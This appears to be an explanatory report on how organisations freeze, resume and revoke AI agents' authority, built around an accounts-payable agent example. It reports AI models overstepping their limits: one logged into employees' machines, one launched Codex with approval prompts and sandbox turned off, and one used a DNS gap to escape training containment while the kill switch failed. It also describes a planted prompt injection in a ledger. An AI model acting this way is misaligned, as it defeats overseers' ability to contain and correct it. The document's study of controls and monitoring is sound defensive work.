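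The sender of the original signal shouldn't lift the freeze alone either. A supplier can't vouch for other suppliers' accounts, and anyone who can forge an alarm may be able to forge an all-clear. The employee who runs the agent shouldn't decide alone, because the backlog gives that person a reason to hurry. A sensible rule is for the investigator to recommend lifting the freeze and a second person, such as the finance director, to approve it.

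The company also needs a rule for a freeze that nobody reviews. A thief can simply wait for a freeze that expires by itself to end, but if the freeze lasts indefinitely, a saboteur can shut the agent down for good with one false alarm. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that make payments, keeps an agent frozen even after a restart and immediately rejects all its requests pending approval. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organisation choose whether an unanswered approval request ends the action or keeps it on hold.

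The accounts-payable agent should stay frozen while its case moves to more senior people. The case could go to a deputy after four hours and to the finance director after a day, while staff pay urgent invoices by hand. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a missing answer is also a reason to stop model training or testing. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

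Eide and Holt warn against leaving no way to restore suspended authority. Operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide faults instead of fixing them.

### Why resuming from a saved state is risky

Many agent systems save checkpoints, records of an agent's progress from which it can continue after an interruption. Restarting the accounts-payable agent takes more than restoring its 9:55 checkpoint, because the checkpoint covers only part of what the agent relied on, and conditions outside it have changed since then.

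Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, express this with a function Γ(s, W), where s is the saved state and W is the state of the outside world. It equals 1 if the assumptions in s hold in W, and 0 if they don't. Suppose the finance manager withdraws an approval at 10:20. Then

Γ(s, W at 9:55) = 1, but Γ(s, W at 11:00) = 0.

The software can restore s perfectly and the agent will still act on an approval that no longer exists.

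Wu and colleagues tested LangGraph, CrewAI, two agents called Hermes and Cline, and E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated environments. They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each, 1,735 runs in all, then restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for five kinds of failure:

| Failure | In the example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The note "supplier file checked" returns, but the checked file doesn't | 67.2% |
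| Saved parts come from different moments | The note and the file both return, but the file predates the check | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | The finance manager has withdrawn an approval | 11.4% |
| A repeated step gives a different result | The agent matches an approved invoice to a different supplier record | 67.7% |
| The restored state has no record of a completed outside action | The agent tries to make a payment that has already gone out | 2.3% |

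All the failures in the second row came from Hermes and Cline, which can restore a project's files without restoring the matching conversation or task history. E2B, which saves files and running programs together, had no failures of the first two kinds. It still had the other three, because restoring a checkpoint cannot undo changes in outside systems, such as a bank's.

Wu and colleagues counted any mismatch that could change the outcome of the task, a broad test, so these figures don't mean that two-thirds of restarts are dangerous. But the 2.3 per cent probably understates the risk for an agent that makes payments, because few of the benchmark tasks changed anything outside the test system.

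Changing the order of the steps doesn't solve the last problem. An agent interrupted between paying and recording the payment may pay twice if it pays first, or never pay if it records first. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the two steps. Acting first led to a repeated or skipped action in 90 workflows, and recording first did so in 93. They therefore recommend support from outside the checkpoint, such as a service that detects repeated requests or a durable record of completed actions.

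Before the agent resumes, the company should recheck these items:

- **Approvals.** *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined agents in production use and found that they store past approvals as reusable grants. Clearing the agent's conversation may leave those grants in place.
- **Facts.** Account numbers, spending limits and staff roles may have changed. Wu and colleagues also found 1,357 references in agents' states that depended on context, such as "now" and "current state". A saved instruction to pay "today" means something different after a three-day freeze, so the agent should store actual dates and version numbers.
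- **Credentials.** A checkpoint may contain an old token. Blycha and colleagues describe a safeguard in NVIDIA's OpenShell, software for running agents in isolation, which issues new credentials at each restart and invalidates the old ones.
- **Completed actions.** The bank statement shows which payments went out, whatever the checkpoint contains.

The newest checkpoint may also be the wrong one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) separates three questions: which state was saved last, which saved state is the latest one fit for use, and whether the agent has permission to continue. If someone tampered with the supplier file overnight, a checkpoint from 9:55 already contains the false account numbers. The accounts-payable agent has little reason to use a checkpoint, since it can start with an empty memory and its invoices, approvals and payments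 are recorded elsewhere.

Resuming an agent can also lose work. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found that a version of CrewAI kept people's approvals after a pause but failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. After the researchers repaired the scheduling code, it completed all 672. The company should therefore check its approved invoices against the bank statement for missing payments as well as duplicates.

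### Bringing back the accounts-payable agent

Suppose the investigator finds that a thief used an employee's password to change forty suppliers' account numbers. The company corrects the file, resets the password and adds a check on future changes. It then restarts the agent with new credentials and an empty memory.

The seven payments that were in the queue at 10:00 carry the old authority epoch, so lifting the freeze doesn't release them. The finance manager checks their account numbers against signed contracts and approves each payment again, starting with the most overdue. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for connecting agents, similarly reconfirms identity and scope before an agent resumes and doesn't automatically resubmit requests that it rejected during the suspension.

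Eide and Holt propose a staged return. The system first works in "shadow mode", where a person confirms every consequential action, and then goes through a supervised trial and an audit. A system whose authority was revoked needs full recertification as well. They give no figures and have not tested the plan, but the company could fill it in like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
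|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Propose payments, which a person releases | 60 proposals in a row with the correct supplier, account and amount |
| Supervised trial | Pay up to 500 euros each and 5,000 a day, with a person checking every payment | 300 correct payments in a row, and the new check catches a false account number planted as a test |
| Audit | The same as in the trial | A reviewer confirms the cause, the repair and the outcome of every affected payment |
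| Restored | Pay up to 20,000 euros each | None |

By the zero-failure formula used for the freeze drills, 60 correct proposals put the error rate below about 5 per cent, and 300 correct payments put it below about 1 per cent. At 33 seconds each, a person can review 60 proposals in about half an hour. If invoices under 500 euros average 250 euros, the daily cap allows 20 payments, so the trial of 300 payments takes 15 working days.

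Small payments are weak evidence about large ones, though, because a thief who still controlled the agent could behave well until the limit rose. The company could therefore raise the limit in steps, to 2,000 and then 5,000 euros, and have a person approve the first payments at each new level.

OpenAI has also restored access in stages, although this involved model research rather than authority granted to an agent. After a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It first restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then judged each workload separately. Many workloads were still paused in mid-August. In October, OpenAI said it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access, according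 to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers.

*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a search for published rules on when AI developers may resume after a pause. The search found no solid framework apart from one for protecting model weights. The closest proposal, by Alaga and Schuett, sets a higher bar for resuming than for pausing. The company could do the same with the accounts-payable agent, suspending it when the estimated chance of fraud exceeds 2.4 per cent and lifting the freeze only once the estimate falls below 1 per cent. With a single threshold, small changes in the estimate could switch the agent on and off repeatedly.

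### When the freeze was a mistake

If only 9 in 100 alarms are real, most freezes will be mistaken, and a three-week return after each one would make the agent useless. When the investigator can show that the alarm was false, for example because a planned file import set it off, the company can restore full authority the same day, but it still has to recheck the queue and settle any unknown outcomes. If the investigator finds nothing, the agent should start with the 500-euro limit, because an unexplained alarm may still be real.

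Suppliers bear part of the cost of a mistaken freeze, so the company should pay overdue invoices first and cover any late fees. Suppliers also need a way to complain. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a challenge should begin with an identifier for the action, which people who never delegated anything to the agent must also be able to use. A supplier could use a reference number for the held payment to find out who is reviewing the case, without seeing the company's internal records.

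### Notice, cure and appeal

Sometimes another organisation imposes the freeze. The bank might block the accounts-payable agent while the company believes nothing is wrong. *Delegation Rights* proposes a process for such disputes between online platforms and users' agents. An agent that passes certification would get protected access, so a platform couldn't exclude it merely for being software. The platform could still suspend it for documented problems, such as abnormal load or unauthorised access to data.

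If the risk is immediate and severe, the platform may suspend the agent before a full review. It has to log its technical reasons and set a time limit. If the risk is disputed or fixable, the agent gets four protections:

1. Notice of the problem.
2. A chance to cure it, for example by correcting the supplier file.
3. An appeal against the platform's decision.
4. Recertification, which restores protected access.

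It also matters who certifies the agent. A platform knows its own systems best but may want to keep out a competitor's agent. A government agency has less reason to favour the platform but may be slow to update its standards. *Delegation Rights* suggests using independent auditors under public oversight when the platform competes with the agent's provider. It would hold platforms responsible for arbitrary exclusions and agent providers responsible for ignoring a revocation.

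Procedure shouldn't slow protection in a clear emergency, because the suspension comes first, but it can in uncertain cases. If the bank had to give 48 hours' notice, the accounts-payable agent could commit 1.44 million euros at its normal rate before the bank stopped it. A bank that fears liability for an arbitrary exclusion may also hesitate, and a detailed notice could reveal to a thief how the bank detected the fraud.

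The bank could limit the danger by capping payments at 500 euros during the notice period and leaving sensitive details out of the first notice. When the time limit on a suspension runs out, the bank should have to decide whether to restore authority, since automatic restoration would reward a thief for waiting. *Delegation Rights* sets no deadlines. Its simulations concern investment and economic incentives, so they give no evidence about how quickly the process would stop an attack.

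### Ending the grant for good

If the investigator concludes that the agent should not return, the company revokes the grant. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) uses "revocation" for ending an agent's active session and "deprovisioning" for permanently removing its identity and entitlements. An identity that is still registered and trusted remains a threat even while inactive, so the company also removes the agent from every access list and transfers or shuts down anything it owned.

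The company should still keep a record of the revocation. *OpenAgenet* records why and when it happened and who ordered it. *Delegation Rights* notes that revocation can also trigger duties to delete data, so before the deletion starts, the company has to decide what it may lawfully keep as evidence.

In law, revocation ends the agent's actual authority but doesn't cancel valid payments or agreements that the agent made earlier. Later acts can also bind the principal, here the company, because the agent may still have ostensible authority, meaning that the principal has led others to believe that the agent may act. Blycha and colleagues explain that the principal remains bound to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. They cite *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879. A man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority, but he was still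 bound to a trader who didn't know. That case concerned a human agent, so it is less certain how it applies to software.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has been agreeing payment dates with a supplier for a year. The company revokes the agent's grant at 10:00, but at 10:04 the agent agrees to pay 8,000 euros on Friday instead of next month. If the supplier hasn't heard about the revocation, it may be able to hold the company to the Friday date.

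Blycha and colleagues propose a revocation instrument to reduce this uncertainty. It combines legal terms with code that carries them out, and the parties agree it in advance. It lists the triggers, such as a breach of contract or an order from the principal, and settles the legal position of acts before and after the trigger. When a trigger occurs, the system takes these steps:

1. It tells the agent's enforcement point to refuse further actions.
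2. It invalidates every credential derived from the grant, including those of sub-agents.
3. It sends the revocation to the enforcement points of the other parties.
4. It records the revocation in a public registry.

A log records when the agent's legal authority ended and when the agent actually stopped. The contract can state that a revocation sent this way counts as notice and specify who bears any loss between those two times. For example, if the company revokes the grant at 10:00 and the bank receives the revocation at 10:03, the contract can determine who pays for a transfer made at 10:02. The contract can also require notice and time to fix a fault before revocation takes effect, or narrow the agent's authority when a full stop would cause serious losses.

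The proposal works best between organisations that have joined the system. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a registry entry may not count as notice to anyone else without legislation to that effect, and they list empirical validation as an open question. For now, the company should write directly to every supplier that has dealt with the agent, which it can identify from the logs it preserved at the start of the investigation.

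## Whether the freeze belongs to authorisation or to incident response

When the unconfirmed signal arrived at 10:00, any of three parties could reasonably have claimed the decision to freeze the accounts-payable agent. The people who write its access policy could have made the next payment fail automatically. The security team could have treated the signal as a possible fraud and decided after reviewing the evidence. A duty manager could have pressed an emergency stop that works separately from both. Who makes the decision affects how quickly payments stop, how much evidence the company needs first, who answers for a mistake, and what the company can truthfully tell an auditor.

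### Authority as a current state

If the freeze belongs to authorisation, it is an ordinary authorisation decision. Shajari, whose ACCA bases an agent's authority on current evidence, treats authority as a reversible state. The accounts-payable agent had permission to pay only while certain conditions held, including that the supplier file was trustworthy. Once the file is in doubt, a payment of 1,000 euros should fail for the same reason as one of 25,000 euros. Nobody has to declare an incident or edit the policy, because the same policy produces a different decision when the facts change. Khan and Syed apply similar reasoning to delegation chains, where trouble at one agent can limit what another may do with a valid credential.

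In *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock describes an agent that reconciles a finance team's accounts every night. It fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance channel. It is also allowed to open support cases with the processor. Because the report is sensitive, the system removes the agent's access to the processor and its support desk when the agent fetches it. The system withholds the report from the model until every enforcement point has confirmed the change. If one doesn't answer, the model never sees the report.

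One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey, but the request fails because that route has already closed. The attack fails without a monitor having to notice it, which is the best argument for putting the freeze in authorisation, since a detector of rare attacks will mostly raise false alarms. Silverlock also prevents anyone, including a manager in a hurry, from lifting the restriction during the task. Work that needs the lost access has to start again as a new task with fresh authorisation.

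However, somebody has to list the right events in advance. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and amount may both be within policy, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A policy would catch this if it defined the task narrowly instead of checking only vendors and amounts. Shajari accepts that a policy requirement protects nobody if the system can't observe or enforce it. Silverlock expects broad rules to block harmless work along with attacks, but gives no figures for how often.

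The authorisation system can also fail. Khan and Syed assume that no attacker controls the components that make and enforce decisions. Silverlock's enforcement points share one policy and one record of restrictions, so a fault in either affects all of them, and the design has to block everything when that happens.

### Stopping as a decision for responders

OpenAI defines an agent incident as a failure or misuse that causes, or could plausibly cause, an unauthorised effect. By that definition, the 10:00 signal is already an incident, even if no money has gone to the wrong account. Responders then stop the work, contain the problem, repair the damage and learn from the incident. They judge the incident's severity by what has changed, what is still active and whether other agents are exposed.

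An access check has a much narrower scope. It can refuse the 10:02 payment, but it can't determine whether the same thief altered the payroll file, where this morning's payments went, or whether to call the police. It also can't weigh a late payment to a struggling supplier against a possible fraud. The company needs a person to investigate and make these decisions, with the authority to accept a loss.

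Sometimes only an investigation reveals an incident. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in July and August 2026. It found three in which misconfigured network isolation had let its models leave their test environments and reach real systems. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The controls that should have blocked the models had failed without raising an alarm.

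Naming a responder also clarifies who is accountable. Blycha and colleagues mention California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, which alleges that the company tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A company facing such a claim would want records of who received each warning, what they knew and why they acted as they did.

The main objection is that people are slow and there are too few of them. If an investigator takes 20 minutes to decide, the accounts-payable agent can make another ten payments, worth about 10,000 euros in total if they are of average size, or 200,000 if each is at the limit. The example detector raises about 109 alarms a day. Investigating them at ten minutes each would take 18 hours, so the company can't investigate every alarm before it freezes the agent.

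OpenAI recommends automating only containment measures that people have approved beforehand and that have clear limits, and leaving serious or ambiguous cases to people. This position largely accepts the case for treating the freeze as authorisation, because an automatic measure with clear limits is very close to an access rule. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who writes that rule and who decides what happens after it is triggered.

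Responders need the authorisation system in any case because, as OpenAI points out, stopping an agent's work and revoking its authority are separate operations. A security team that can only shut down programs cannot revoke an agent's authority.

### A stop outside normal policy

A separate emergency stop is meant to work even when the policy system is slow, wrong or under an attacker's control. AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), a draft specification for managing agents' access, makes the kill switch the highest-priority operation, so it can't wait behind ordinary access decisions. The operator can apply it to one session, one agent, or every agent that acts for a particular person or organisation. The switch must take effect everywhere within 60 seconds, during which the accounts-payable agent could make one payment at most.

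But the AEGIS switch is not fully separate from authorisation. Anyone able to press it could shut down agents that are working properly, so only authorised people may use it, and the draft suggests that a senior person should confirm the order. The switch may be unable to check who is pressing it if the company's identity service is down, and the 60 seconds may not start if the senior person can't be reached.

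Suppose the access policy fails to stop payments in 1 freeze out of 100, and the emergency stop fails 1 time in 20. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in 1 freeze out of 2,000. Now suppose that half of the policy failures come from an outage of the identity service, and that the emergency stop needs the same service. The chance that both fail becomes

0.005 + 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00525,

or about 1 in 190. The shared service has removed most of the benefit of having a second control.

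AEGIS also never restores a revoked identity. After pressing the switch, the company has to issue a new identity and new grants, even if the alarm was false. A mistaken revocation is therefore much harder to undo than a mistaken suspension, so an operator with only this switch has a reason to hesitate. The switch doesn't affect any authority that a sub-agent holds independently, which protects unrelated work but could leave a hijacked sub-agent active. AEGIS is at version 0.1, and the draft includes no test results.

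Hardware can provide more separation. Blycha and colleagues cite NVIDIA's announcement of its Open Agent Safety Platform, which confines each agent to a sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. An attacker who took over the agent's computer would still have to defeat that hardware. This helps against an agent that tries to break out, but the accounts-payable agent could keep paying a fraudster without leaving its sandbox.

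The company may be able to stop payments more simply by telephoning the bank and asking it to block the account. The call doesn't depend on the company's network, identity service or access policy, but the block also stops the treasury agent's loan repayments and anything else that uses the account. The bank needs a way to verify the caller that doesn't depend on the company's email, since a thief could otherwise call and get the account blocked.

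### Microsoft Entra: from a finding to a blocked token

In Microsoft Entra, the identity service whose detections appeared earlier, a responder decides whether an agent is compromised and an access policy enforces that decision. After investigating a flagged agent, the responder can select "confirm compromise". According to Microsoft, this raises the agent's risk level to high, which triggers any policy the customer has configured to block high-risk agents. Entra then refuses the agent's next request for a token. The responder doesn't have to know every service the agent uses, and the policy can be written without defining in advance what a compromise looks like.

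The block works only at certain moments. According to Microsoft, Entra evaluates access policies when it issues or refreshes a token. Some services can also react to specific events almost at once, but the company using Entra has to check which ones do. A token that the agent already holds can keep working until it expires, so Farooque (2026) overstates the effect in *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra*, a Microsoft blog post, by writing that blocking tokens halts a compromised agent immediately.

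It also matters how the agent gets its access:

| How the agent reaches a service | Does a block on high-risk agent identities stop it? |
|---|---|
| With its own agent identity | Yes, at its next token request |
| With a user account created for the agent | No; the account needs its own policy |
| On behalf of a signed-in employee | No; the policy has to target the employee |
| With an API key, a fixed password for software | No; Entra issues no token that it could refuse |

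Microsoft warns that Entra allows every token request from an agent by default. The agent-risk condition is still in preview, and Microsoft tells administrators to create the blocking policy in "report-only" mode, which records what it would have blocked. If a company forgets to switch the policy on, Entra will record the agent's access but won't freeze the agent. For agents that use their own identity, the policy can only block access, so it can't limit the accounts-payable agent to 500-euro payments.

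Entra also has something like an emergency stop. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes three policies that together temporarily suspend every agent in an organisation. They block agents' own identities, agents' user accounts, and people who try to sign in to agents. Microsoft recommends trying all three in report-only mode before enforcing them. Doing this during an attack would waste time, so the organisation should run the trial in advance.

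Disabling agent identities may cause some Microsoft products to fail and others to fall back to an ordinary software identity without agent-specific tracking and controls. A freeze could then leave an agent running where the agent policies don't apply. The freeze also depends on Entra, so it gives no protection if Entra itself fails.

### AIR: from an incident to a new rule

Entra passes a responder's finding to an access policy. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) goes further and turns each incident into a new rule for later work. Each rule specifies the tool that activates it, the condition that counts as an incident and the repair to carry out. For the accounts-payable agent, a rule might activate after every payment, check whether the money went to an account that changed that day and, if so, ask the bank to recall the payment.

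The system then works through these steps:

1. The agent completes a step, such as running some code.
2. If the step used a tool that a rule names, the agent examines its surroundings and decides whether the rule's condition holds.
3. If it does, the agent carries out the repair and ends the task.
4. The agent helps to write a guardrail, a rule that checks future plans before any tool runs. In the example, the guardrail might block any plan to pay an account that changed within the past day.

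Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on agents that wrote code, handled objects in a simulated home or used a web browser. Their tables show that it detected 542 of 567 incidents in the coding tests, all 143 in the home and 44 of 47 in the browser. They then ran a sample of tasks three times, keeping the guardrails from earlier rounds:

| Agent | Tasks in each round | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guardrails at the end |
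|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated home | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine guardrails were enough to prevent 54 incidents, so each must have covered several similar tasks. But all three rounds used the same tasks, so the results show that AIR can prevent repeat incidents but are much weaker evidence of how it would handle a new kind of attack. The incident counts also don't show how much legitimate work the guardrails blocked.

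In a separate test, AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks. The true rate could still be as high as 3.5 per cent, by the zero-failure formula used for the freeze drills. That would mean up to 350 false alarms a day at 10,000 runs a day. The checks also made harmless tasks take about 40 per cent longer.

AIR's main weakness as a freeze is that it looks for an incident only after the step has finished. Xiao and colleagues treated the result as impossible to undo in 18 of the 25 categories of coding risk. The agent took about seven seconds on average to recognise a coding incident. That is quick for incident response but too late once the agent has deleted a file or published a password, so the guardrail helps only with later tasks.

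The agent also judges its own behaviour. If planted text has persuaded it that the fraudster's account is genuine, it may answer the check wrongly and then help to write a bad rule. Xiao and colleagues suggest sending low-confidence cases to a person, but a deceived agent may be confident. Silverlock's more cautious design collects evidence from outside the model and proposes changes to an access policy, which a policy owner must approve before they apply to future tasks. For payments, the company could combine the two by having AIR draft guardrails and the finance and security teams approve them.

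### How standards and laws divide the control

The main US catalogue of security controls, NIST's SP 800-53, spreads the freeze over several families of controls. European law also divides it, partly by who has to act:

| Provision | What it requires | Where it places the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-3(8) | Enforce the revocation of access when the security attributes of users, programs or resources change, on a timetable that the organisation sets | Authorisation |
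| NIST AC-2(13) | Disable a person's account within a set time after discovering a significant risk | Account management, after someone discovers the risk |
| NIST IR-4(5) | Be able to disable a system automatically after specified security violations | Incident response |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design high-risk systems so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure and bring them to a safe state | A stop control for the overseer |
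| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities when there is reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk | Incident response |
| EU algorithmic-trading rules | Check orders against limits before they go out, and be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | Authorisation and an emergency stop |

NIST places an automatic shutdown under incident response, so automation alone doesn't make a freeze part of authorisation. AC-2(13) shows how incident response and authorisation can work together, since a person or monitor discovers the risk and the account system acts on it. NIST wrote that control for people such as disgruntled employees, so a company would have to extend it to agents.

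Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build the means to stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to suspend its use when necessary, and to assign competent people with the authority to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the Act's high-risk categories, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The high-risk categories include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not paying company invoices, so the accounts-payable agent would probably fall outside both articles.

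The trading rules are the closest match for an agent that moves money. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to apply limits on price, value and volume before sending an order. It also requires a kill function that can cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once. Firms need both because correct limits can still let through many small, harmful orders, and a kill function acts only after a person or system has noticed a problem.

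A third control in the same regulation combines automatic and human decisions. After a trading strategy has executed a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Trading venues must also have their own kill function for when a firm is technically unable to cancel its orders. This gives firms a way to stop orders from outside their own systems, as the telephone call to the bank does for the accounts-payable agent.

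### A coding agent that goes beyond its task

File deletion is a hard test for any freeze because it can finish in a fraction of a second. Agents in Anthropic's log deleted remote code branches, so they evidently had enough access to do it.

Suppose a coding agent starts deleting 1,000 files by mistake at ten a second, so that it finishes in 100 seconds. A responder who needs three minutes to open the alert saves none of them. An emergency stop that takes effect 35 seconds after the first deletion saves 650. A rule that limits deletion to the task's temporary folder saves all 1,000 if they are outside that folder. If the agent deletes the wrong file inside the folder, only a backup can restore it.

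An account from OpenAI shows that access limits are useful but don't stop an agent from misusing access it already has. OpenAI tested a new monitor by replaying internal sessions in which a model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. In one, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging in to other live machines. It got into machines belonging to the employee it was working for, but its attempts on other employees' machines failed.

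The failed attempts suggest that ordinary access limits worked, whatever the model intended. On the employee's own machines, the model seems to have had valid access but no good reason to use it. Granting narrower access for the task would have stopped that too. Without that restriction, the company depends on a monitor or a person to check why the agent is using those machines.

In another missed case, the model started a second copy of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with a setting that turns off its approval prompts and sandbox, although the job didn't require it. A responder might reasonably let this pass once and then ask why the agent could choose the setting. The useful response is to add an access rule that blocks the setting. For coding agents, then, authorisation is the better place to prevent the first harmful action, while incident response is better used to find out which rule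 was missing.

### OpenAI's September training run

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model was working on an information-retrieval task in a closed training environment. It tried to reach search engines directly and failed. 北京商报 reports that it then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses, and used that gap to contact a public chatbot.

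The monitoring worked fairly well, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. The model ran for another two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

| Time after the breach | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 15 minutes | The monitoring system raised an alert |
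| About 18 minutes | Human reviewers received it |
| About 45 minutes | Under OpenAI's August rule, the run should have stopped by now unless staff had shown the alert to be false |
| About 2 hours 45 minutes | The model stopped running |

The 45-minute figure assumes that the rule's 30-minute limit, which Fortune (2026) also reported, started at the alert.

This case involved both authorisation and incident response. The network filter, which acted as the access control, blocked the obvious routes but missed one. The monitor and the reviewers warned OpenAI quickly, but the early warning did little good because the automatic shutdown that should have backed up the filter also failed.

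OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its newest generation of models, although only one run had reached the internet. No ordinary access rule would have triggered that pause, because somebody had to judge whether other runs might have the same weakness and whether the delay was worth it. OpenAI also decided not to restart the affected run. It blocked the DNS route at two independent layers and planned a new run with more work on the model's alignment.

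On 18 November, OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the controls for research. Training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, the system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

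Thirty-five seconds is about 250 times shorter than two and a half hours, but it is counted from the order, so it excludes the time needed to notice a problem. If an alert again took 15 minutes and the order followed automatically, the model would have 15 minutes and 35 seconds to act, and the stop would account for less than 4 per cent of that. Faster detection would therefore shorten the exposure far more than a faster stop. A time limit also doesn't show how likely the stop is to fail, which was the problem in September.

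OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, because it didn't rely on the stop alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal model use that involves tools. The barriers also need regular testing against attack. When OpenAI had its strongest models test the new training environment, the findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated.

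During a training run, OpenAI can throw away a model's unfinished output, but the company using the accounts-payable agent has suppliers waiting and payments that may already be at the bank. Even if it stopped the agent's model within 35 seconds, it would still have to deal with the queue and the payment sub-agent.

### Comparing the three placements

| | Authorisation | Incident response | Separate emergency stop |
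|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The next action, once the signal has reached the decision point | Usually minutes or hours | Seconds or a minute after the order, if it works |
| Evidence needed | A listed condition has failed, or the system can't confirm it | Enough for a responder to judge | A serious suspicion |
| Who answers for a mistake | The owner of the policy | The named responder | The person who ordered the stop, or the owner of an automatic one |
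| Independence from other failures | Low, because it needs the identity, policy and monitoring systems | Moderate, because people can use other channels but often act through the same systems | High only if it has its own credentials and its own way to block the agent |
| Claim that it can support | No action passes this checkpoint while the condition fails | The company knows what happened and has dealt with the cause | The company can stop the agent even when normal policy has failed |

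Access rules, investigation and the emergency stop are each insufficient alone. An access rule can block the 10:02 payment, but finding the stolen password takes an investigator, who would be too slow to stop the payment. The emergency stop is useful when both have failed, but it is a poor way to handle a doubtful invoice.

The company should therefore keep the agent's current authority in the authorisation system and let several parties reduce it. At 10:00 the rule on the supplier file suspends payments automatically. A responder investigates and decides whether to keep the suspension, narrow it or recommend lifting it. The authorisation system records and enforces each decision, so the bank's interface doesn't receive conflicting instructions from the access and security teams. The emergency stop needs a route outside that system because it must work when the system fails.

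This arrangement makes incident response responsible for the freeze without requiring an investigator to start it. People make the business decision in advance, when they approve the automatic rule, which answers the likely objection that no human is involved. They can also set the rule's limits according to how much harm a mistake could do. A hospital might allow a rule to stop an agent from ordering new supplies, but require a person to decide before stopping an agent that schedules urgent care.

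Each claim in the table also needs its own evidence. Freeze drills can test whether payments get past the checkpoint. Incident records can show whether responders found the cause and how long they took. To test the emergency stop, the company has to switch off the identity and policy services in a copy of its system and then order the stop. If the company tests it only while those services are working, it will learn very little about whether the stop works when they fail.

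OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue a frontier training run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of those industries. A safety case for the accounts-payable agent would have to argue separately that the checkpoint works, that the responders can do their jobs, and that the emergency stop doesn't depend on whatever has failed.
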